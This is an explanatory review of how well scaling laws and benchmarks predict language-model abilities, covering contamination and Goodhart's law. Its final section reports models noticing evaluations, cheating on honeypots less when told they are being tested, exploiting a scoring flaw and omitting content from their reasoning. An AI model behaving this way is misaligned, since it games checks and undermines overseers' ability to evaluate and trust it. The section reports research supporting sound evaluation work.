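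Steady improvement can look sudden when a test gives credit only for fully correct answers. Suppose an arithmetic problem takes ten steps and earns a mark only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.5, independently, solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 0.95, 60%. If the single-step probability rises steadily, the success rate on whole problems stays near zero at first and then climbs sharply. Plotting the logarithm of the success rate removes the sharp climb, because it is ten times the logarithm of the single-step probability. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 used an average of logarithms of this kind.

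Scoring explains only some of the jumps. Lourie and colleagues conclude in their review that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it, and cite later work in which some jumps remained. One of those studies, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, tied the jumps to loss thresholds below which a model starts to do better than chance. Developers could then use the threshold to predict when a model would gain an ability, but only after an earlier model had crossed it.

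A smoother metric also changes what is being predicted. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for nine correct steps out of ten. The smooth metric is useful for forecasting if we know how to convert it into the share of sums that are correct. We can do that in this example because there are ten steps and they are independent, but most benchmarks don't provide that information. In multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers, and these can rise along with the probability of the right one.

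Inverse scaling, where larger models perform worse, is harder to attribute to the choice of metric, since a less abrupt metric would usually still show a decline, only a more gradual one. On some tasks, performance falls and then recovers as models grow, so a rule fitted only to the decline would predict the wrong direction for larger models.

### Three other ways to predict

Researchers have responded to these failures by changing either the measure they predict from or the outcome they predict. The table compares three alternatives. The errors are averages in percentage points, but the tests differ too much for the figures to rank the methods.

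| Method | Fitted to | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct law (December 2025) | Runs with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations | Runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, on 12 benchmarks | 2.0 |
| NeuNeu (2026) | 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters | The last 80% of other runs, given the first 20%, on 66 tasks | 2.0 |
| Attainable scores (2026) | Public models from one period | Public models from the next period, on six benchmarks | 2.2 |

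*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by researchers at Apple, predicts accuracy directly from compute, without using loss. Its formula is −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If α were 0.3, a model with a rescaled accuracy of 50% would reach 71% with ten times the compute. The formula has two free parameters, compared with nine in the two-stage method, and it has no first stage whose errors a second stage could magnify.

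Apple's researchers trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters. Their prediction errors for the larger models ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula, which allowed the curve to bend, did slightly worse on average, with an error of 2.5 points.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores can be predicted when one team keeps its training recipe and data the same. But the team extrapolated only 6.7 times, much less than OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation. It also fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. The law therefore can't predict when a model will begin to succeed at a task that all smaller models fail.

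**NeuNeu.** *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, which predicts a language model's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual tokens. The paper compares NeuNeu with an S-shaped curve that predicts scores from loss. The researchers gave the curve the true loss at each later stage, so its average error of 3.6 points came entirely from the step between loss and score. The curve did about four times worse on families of models that were not in the training data than on repeat runs of familiar ones.

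The researchers also tried a version of NeuNeu that received the average loss instead of the individual probabilities, and a version that received only past scores. On eight of the ten main tasks, the version with only past scores was more accurate than the one that also had the average loss. Average loss seems to add little to a model's past scores, at least for predicting the rest of the same training run.

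Developers often need to choose between two ways of training a model. NeuNeu correctly predicted which would turn out better 77% of the time, compared with about 64% for the S-curve. It also gives a range for each prediction, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 78% of the time. But it has 19.5 million free parameters, so nobody can inspect it to see what it relies on, and it needs data from the first fifth of a training run before it can predict the rest.

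Companies usually put a model through post-training before releasing it, to teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, and the results vary widely between companies. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. Using about 7,000 models, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. By this curve, the attainable score on a set of hard mathematics problems is 54% with 10²⁴ operations.

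They then checked whether 98% of the next period's models also fell below the curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 points of that. On mathematics, too many new models beat the curve fitted to the earliest period, because post-training had improved. A flat line fitted without compute missed by 3.6 points on average across the benchmarks, so including compute helps, but the target is not very demanding. The first period covered about two years, but the later periods, on which the curves were tested, lasted only three months each. The test also covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so the curves were extrapolated in time but only interpolated in compute.

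A comparison of models before and after post-training found that models fresh from pretraining were already close to the attainable score on a broad test of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A rule based on pretraining should therefore predict scores more reliably on tests of knowledge than on tests of reasoning.

### When equal loss means equal ability

The claim that two models with the same loss will get the same scores is weaker, because it doesn't predict what those scores will be, but it has held up better. According to Lourie and colleagues, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that it holds across changes in a model's size, settings, internal design and method of cutting text into tokens, provided that the pretraining data stay the same.

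This is compatible with the reversals between C4 and RedPajama, because the training data changed in those cases. It also lets developers use loss without an S-curve. If two designs are trained on the same text, the one with the lower loss should be the better model, whatever the benchmark scores are. Lourie's group relied on this when they used small models to decide where to put normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal numbers within a manageable range. Their experiments favoured putting the layers before each main step as models grow. Researchers had already reached that answer over several years, so the result served as a check on the method.

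The condition about data is severe, however. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the training recipes and text collections published each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better text had cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They had to measure ability with benchmarks, since loss can't fairly compare models trained on different text. If their small experiments are representative, the correspondence between loss and ability holds only when developers don't change the training text, which is what has improved their models most.

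### A sevenfold faster fall

Outsiders rarely see the losses of leading models, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published perplexity figures for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

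*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two connected straight lines to the figures for loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. By these lines, loss fell more in the nine months after February than in the previous three years.

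A rule that extended the old trend in loss over time has failed. OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether the loss law failed too, because the law predicts loss from model size and data, and the chart gives only dates. A chart of the same losses against compute would help to settle this, and Raschka (2026) wished for one in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Under the law, steady growth in compute should make loss fall more and more slowly. So OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, or improved its methods or data enough to change the constants in the formula. In the second case, a law fitted to the older models would have predicted losses that were too high.

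gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an unexciting explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research and spare computing power at once. On this account the break is mostly a company catching up. The measurements may also be partly at fault. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's test set was small, and that the company had changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the average loss per token if nobody corrects for it. The blog's author doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact.

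The first problem with rules that turn loss into scores is that developers may apply them to losses no earlier model has reached. On the invented benchmark above, a model with a loss of 2.0 would gain 4 points in a year on the old trend and 24 in a year on the new one. On the new trend, a developer would soon be using untested parts of the curve, where an unnoticed ceiling matters most.

The larger problem is that the curve relating loss to benchmark scores shifts. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this improvement, because developers measure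 it before that stage begins. Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling law and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but also calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Measured ability has risen both faster and more slowly than training loss would have predicted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's loss was falling slowly in that period, so a curve of scores against loss fitted before 2024 would have predicted too little progress. In 2026 the loss began to fall faster, but two indices of capability stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring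 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A curve fitted just before the faster fall began would have predicted too much progress. METR's tentative explanation, in a note of 5 December, is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers.

One remedy is to include release date in the prediction. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using loss and release date predicted their scores on a capability index well (R² of 0.90). At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. Measuring loss on web pages instead of code made little difference, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's chart is misleading because it uses only code.

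The release date stands in for whatever companies learned to do after pretraining, so the formula works only while they keep learning at the same rate. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, which they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into post-training, and the 6.9 points a year could easily rise. Ivanov is unsure that his estimate would hold in that situation.

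## How well do benchmark scores predict behaviour on new tasks and in real use?

Companies rarely publish a model's pretraining loss, but anyone can look up its benchmark scores. People who choose a model by its scores assume the scores indicate how it will do on new questions or in their own work. Researchers have tested several methods for predicting results on other tests. Predicting results at work is harder, and there is much less evidence about it.

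### A few numbers behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a large table of scores contains a lot of repetition. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this repetition to make predictions without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public models on eight benchmarks, which covered subjects including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way.

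They summarised the table by principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model. Each further sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the scores. Of the other two, one depends mainly on mathematics and programming together and the other mainly on programming.

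To predict accuracy on a further test, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the three numbers:

accuracy = h / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃))).

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers, and a, b₁, b₂, b₃ and h are free parameters. The fitted ceiling, h, was usually 1. Like the curve that converts loss into accuracy, this one predicts accuracy, but it uses other scores as input instead of loss. Within a model family, S₁ rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so compute alone is a poor guide for comparing models from different developers.

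The researchers fitted the curve to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. For the arithmetic, they used even weaker models and left out a mathematics benchmark that would have made prediction too easy. The curve predicted where scores would start to rise sharply, even though the models it was fitted to did little better than guessing. Predictions from training compute were much less accurate. A small improvement over guessing is easier to see with dozens of models than with five, whose scores may look flat even as they start to rise.

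They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 more models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model in the fit. The formulas still predicted the scores accurately. This is stronger evidence than the earlier results, for which the scores already existed, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit unreleased models.

There is less evidence about agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues held back the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks to test their predictions. The predictions were accurate, but they covered only three cases: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, and GPT-4 on the other.

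This kind of formula, called an observational scaling law, can predict a new model's score on a test only if some weaker models' scores on that test are available. It therefore cannot predict performance on a task that no model has tried.

### Does a test measure what it is named after?

The researchers chose the names "reasoning" and "programming" for two of the three numbers after they saw which benchmarks had the most weight. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists developed this idea in the 1950s for qualities they could not observe directly, such as personality traits.

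Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), explains how to check whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should be more like each other than like those from a history quiz. If the rankings from all benchmarks are equally similar, the scores are evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks but not of a separate mathematical ability.

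Kearns compared the scores of a large sample of models from a public leaderboard on 19 varied tasks, such as following a chain of true and false statements or recommending films. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and 0.48 after he allowed for model size. When scores on such different tasks are this correlated, it is hard to show that any group of tasks measures something distinct.

Kearns objects that observational scaling laws treat all variation in scores as ability, including the effects of badly worded questions and wrong answer keys. He also thinks that their main component largely stands in for model size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, has three layers. A model's size influences its abilities, the abilities influence its scores, and each score has an error of its own. In simplified form,

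ability = w × log(size) + variation between models of the same size

log-odds of a correct answer = weighted sum of abilities + error.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and using them makes the curve of score against ability S-shaped. The model has five abilities, which the fitting procedure finds without anyone defining them in advance.

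To test it, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the left-out task, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20% on it. The table gives the average squared error in log-odds.

| Prediction from | Weaker models (used in the fit) | Strongest models (held out) |
|---|---|---|
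| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling law | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

Size alone was the worst predictor on all 19 tasks. This counts somewhat against Kearns's own complaint about observational laws, because a component that was only a proxy for size could not have predicted so much better than size does.

The advantage of his model over observational laws is much less certain. Its error was smaller on 12 of the 19 tasks, and the difference in average error was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). About 70% of the improvement came from a single task. Without that task, the average error is 0.89 for his model and 0.99 for observational laws. Neither method is precise. On a task where guessing scores zero, a typical error for the better method would turn a true accuracy of 80% into a prediction of about 58% or 92%.

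Kearns also claims that the abilities in his structured model are easier to interpret. A standard factor model, which ignores size and assumes straight-line relations, found one dominant ability that explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. In the structured model, the three largest abilities explained 41%, 36% and 14%. A version that kept the S-shape but left out size split the variation almost identically, so the S-shape seems to account for most of the difference. Including size did improve the balance between fit and complexity, as measured by the Akaike criterion, which Hitchcock and Sober recommend as a guard against overfitting.

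### Rating the questions

Both of these methods predict a model's average score on a test. Someone with a particular question needs to know whether the model will answer it correctly, but an average of 80% implies the same odds for every question. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels").

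1. **Rate the questions.** GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales are for general abilities such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five are for fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains, since ten easy sums are harder to get all right than one. Five people rated a sample, and their agreed ratings were close to GPT-4o's.
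2. **Test a model.** The model answers all the questions. For each scale, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand, using only questions that demand no more than that level on every other scale.
3. **Read off its abilities.** The ability is the level at which the fitted curve falls to 50%. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should get about half the questions at level 4 right. The 18 abilities make up its profile.
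4. **Predict new questions.** A random forest, which averages the verdicts of many simple decision trees, learns from the model's past successes and failures which ratings go with failure. It also takes account of how easily someone could guess the answer. It then gives a probability of success for any question that has ratings.

The random forest predicts directly from the ratings. The profile is mainly for people to read, and comparing it by eye with a question's demands gives a rougher prediction.

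The researchers applied this to 15 models and compared it with two rival predictors. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained to predict success from the text of the question. The other was a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words. The table shows how often each predictor gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. Guessing would give 0.50.

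| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Trained Llama model | Summary of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the trained Llama model at ranking questions, but they are better on new benchmarks, where the summary of words is useless. The probabilities based on the ratings are also more accurate. They differ from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for the trained Llama model. Accurate probabilities matter to someone deciding whether a question is safe to leave to a model, because a predictor can rank questions well and still be overconfident about all of them.

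Still, 0.75 means ranking one pair in four wrongly, and the averages hide a larger drop for the strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports that between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the figure for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, while the figure for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers think they had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the scales would need many harder questions to be useful for them.

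Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the method, reports in its article *ADeLe* that the method is about 88% accurate in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. The figure seems to come from the ranking measure, which is 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model on familiar tasks, but 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. This measure is based on ranking pairs and is not a percentage of correct predictions. Readers of the article could easily expect more of the method on unfamiliar tasks than its own tests support.

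The ratings can also help check construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does. Zhou and colleagues required a benchmark to contain a good range of demands on the abilities it is supposed to test and low demands on all others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. For example, the questions in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied most in how much searching through text they required. A hospital that wanted help with dosages could learn more from this test about whether a model finds the right information in a patient's notes than about whether it calculates correctly.

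### A mechanism or a tidier rule?

Zhou and colleagues say that their method gives causal explanations, and there is a reasonable case for this. One small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The method explains the gap by comparing the model's ability with what the problems demand. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning is 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands 2, while a typical hard olympiad problem demands 4 or 5 on some of the reasoning scales.

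The profile can also be used to predict how the model would score if its abilities were different. If this model's quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score should hardly change, but if it fell to 1, the score should drop a great deal. Woodward's definition of a mechanism requires this kind of prediction, about how the output would change if a component changed.

The objection is that an ability in this sense is a summary of successes and failures. If a model's ability in logic is 3 because it fails most questions above level 3, then saying it failed because its ability was too low adds little to saying it usually fails questions like this. The study also did not raise or lower one ability inside a model to test whether the scores changed as predicted. The scales come from research on how people, animals and machines think, so they may not correspond to separate parts of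 a language model.

Rydberg could estimate gallium's constants from those of neighbouring elements and predict two of its spectral lines, although he did not know that the terms in his formula corresponded to energies. An ability profile seems closer to Rydberg's constants than to Bohr's theory. It organises many results and helps to predict new ones, but it does not identify what inside the model produces them. Developers could test whether the abilities cause the results by training a model to improve in one ability and checking whether it improved only on questions that demand that ability.

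Two systems can also get the same answers in different ways. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. A commission concluded that his abilities were genuine. Then the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was watching for slight changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping, and no number of further sums from the same questioners would have revealed this.

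Mitchell's group looked for something similar in three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. For each puzzle, the models had to work out a rule from examples, apply it to a new grid and state it. When they got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other stated rules were wrong or fitted the examples in an unintended way. A model may not accurately describe how it reached an answer, so 30% is only a rough guide to how often the models used an unintended method. A model that did so could fail on puzzles where that method doesn't work, and its score on the original puzzles would not show this.

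### From tests to paid work

Psychologists call a test's ability to forecast a later outcome its predictive validity. To measure it for a benchmark, researchers would have to compare many models' scores with how well each model did a particular kind of work. ADeLe's tests on new benchmarks are a step towards this, although they predict answers to other benchmark questions. The comparisons with actual work cover only a few models.

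The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to real work than most tests. AI agents attempt freelance projects that people had paid for, and the index is the share of results at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

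Many users would not expect a gap that large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for tasks that are difficult, very complex or long. A small difference on single steps can become a large one on whole projects, as it can on arithmetic problems that earn a mark only if every step is right. Suppose a project takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 92.5% of the time, independently, completes 21% of projects, and one that gets each step right 95.7% of the time completes 41%. On a test of single steps, the two agents would score only about 3 points apart. By the same arithmetic, the best agent of October 2025 would already have got 83% of steps right.

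The calculation simplifies real projects, where some mistakes hardly matter and agents can correct others. It explains how models with similar scores on short tests could get very different results on projects, but predicting the index would require knowing how many steps the projects take and how mistakes in them combine. A gap between two models also doesn't show that benchmarks in general are bad at predicting performance on paid work, since benchmarks with longer and harder tasks might have predicted it well.

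Scores may also rank models correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The index could still rank the models correctly, but an employer would also need to know what score corresponds to acceptable work, and that score probably differs from job to job.

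An agent that can check its work may not do so, so ability is only part of what matters to an employer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as what it can do.

Even an accurate forecast of how well a model does a task may mislead a business about what it will gain from the model. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

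The extra code could be as good as the code written before, because a release also requires deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total time per release falls by 23%, which allows 30% more releases. Programmers may also have produced more code for each release, or code that needed more checking. We can't tell from the two totals which explanation is right.

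The study is weak evidence about whether coding benchmarks predict coding ability, because it did not compare models with different scores. It is much better evidence against using the amount of code as a proxy for finished software. A manager who correctly predicted a 180% rise in coding activity and planned for the same percentage rise in releases would have expected more than twice as many releases as the company produced.

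## What happens when models are trained for the test or notice it?

Hydrogen gave off the same light before and after Balmer published his formula. But the companies that build language models want high scores and can study a benchmark before they train the next model. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. So a rule that fitted every earlier model can fail on the next one because people have started to rely on it.

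### Leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard benchmark for programming. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change fixes the bug without breaking anything else. OpenAI created this version in 2024, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too.

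OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the hidden tests were faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, but the bug report never mentioned that name, so correct repairs that used another name failed. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Even a very capable model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

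The second reason is contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers were in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included details recalled from the software's release notes, among them a parameter that the tests required but the problem did not clearly specify. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details of the benchmark. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem.

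This proves that the models had been trained on part of the test, but not how many points each gained from it. A curve fitted to models with little exposure will mispredict the scores of models with more, and outsiders can't tell which models those are. The two faults also make each other worse, because recalling the answer may be almost the only way to pass a problem with an unstated requirement. Near the top of the scale, the benchmark therefore partly ranks models by what was in their training data.

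OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of its tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If the estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes, which could account for most of the score above 70%.

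Developers can search their training data for leaked test problems before they train. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark problems to check for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this can't cover what a model read earlier in training. It also would find no leak if a developer trained on thousands of new problems in the style of the benchmark.

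### Practising for the test

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called this practice "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Like working through past exam papers, this training isn't cheating and may teach a good deal. But it makes comparisons misleading when some models have had more of it than others.

Researchers compared public models on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models from after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute, which looked like the result of two years of better methods. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on examples of the task and tested them again, the newer models' advantage disappeared.

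Training all the models equally on the type of question in a test also made some sudden jumps in ability more gradual. Small models that had scored no better than guessing did better than that after the training, so part of the jump had come from learning how to take the test. Scores after equal training should therefore be easier to predict from small models than raw scores are.

On those two benchmarks, the correction made the models' scores almost fully comparable again. It is harder to apply elsewhere because it requires training the model further, and companies rarely let outsiders do this freely with their best models. Giving every model the same practice would also not remove memorised answers. The corrected score estimates how well a model could do after preparation, which is more useful to a researcher comparing training methods than to a customer who will use the model as sold.

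### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". This can happen even if no test questions leak and no model is trained for the test, because choosing the model version with the highest score weakens the link between score and ability.

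Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest test score. The versions' true abilities, in points, follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 3. Each version's score is its true ability plus an independent amount, averaging zero, from factors that affect only this test, such as luck or how well the format suits the model.

| Standard deviation of the test-specific part | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected ability |
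|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 70.6 | 65.3 |
| 6 | 76.8 | 63.4 |

The winning score rises down the table while the winner's ability falls. In the middle row, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across all versions, but only about 0.38 among the top tenth by score. Anyone who checked the benchmark on a wide range of models would have found it reliable, yet it would have been a poor way to choose between the best few.

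The developer could detect the problem with a second test that played no part in the choice. If its quirks were unrelated to those of the first, the winner in the middle row would on average score 65.3 on it. This works only as long as nobody uses the second test for selection too.

Training a model to raise its score is riskier than using the score to choose between models, because training changes the model and, like the drugs in the CAST trial, may improve the measure without improving the outcome. The risk depends on the benchmark. If the easiest way to score well is to become good at programming, training for the score will mostly produce models that program well.

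### Models that notice

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers usually detect it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

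Other figures are much lower, mostly because they count something else. Anthropic's investigators looked at the model's internal workings as well as its words, and counted only cases where treating the situation as a test seemed to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share by that standard was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. These numbers don't support a trend line, although awareness has clearly become more common.

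Anthropic has said that a model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict when the model suspects it is being tested, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. This is quite likely, since a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

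A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for prediction only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Experiments that change this awareness provide better evidence. According to Hobbhahn, models did more covert harm when researchers removed it and less when researchers added it.

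Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a honeypot, a task designed to tempt the model to cheat. When one line was added at the start, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

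Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on peralice's whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet it exploited an accidental flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, even though the honeypot results would have led people to expect a large improvement in honesty. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and one flawed task can't establish how the model behaves in general. The result does suggest that a good record on honeypots may partly reflect skill at recognising them.

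### Is the worry overstated?

The 96% figure is of little use without the corresponding figure for real work. If a model suspects a test nearly everywhere, its suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests may be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and on 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation tasks, evaluators will see it cheat about 1.4% of the time. Customers will see a similar rate, 1.9%, if it also suspects a test in 90% of real tasks, but 9.1% if it suspects one in only 10%.

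Models sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one. A commenter on *Predicting LLM safety before release* notes that errors from software tools, or files that change unexpectedly, seem to prompt models to say they suspect a test, in real use as well as in simulations.

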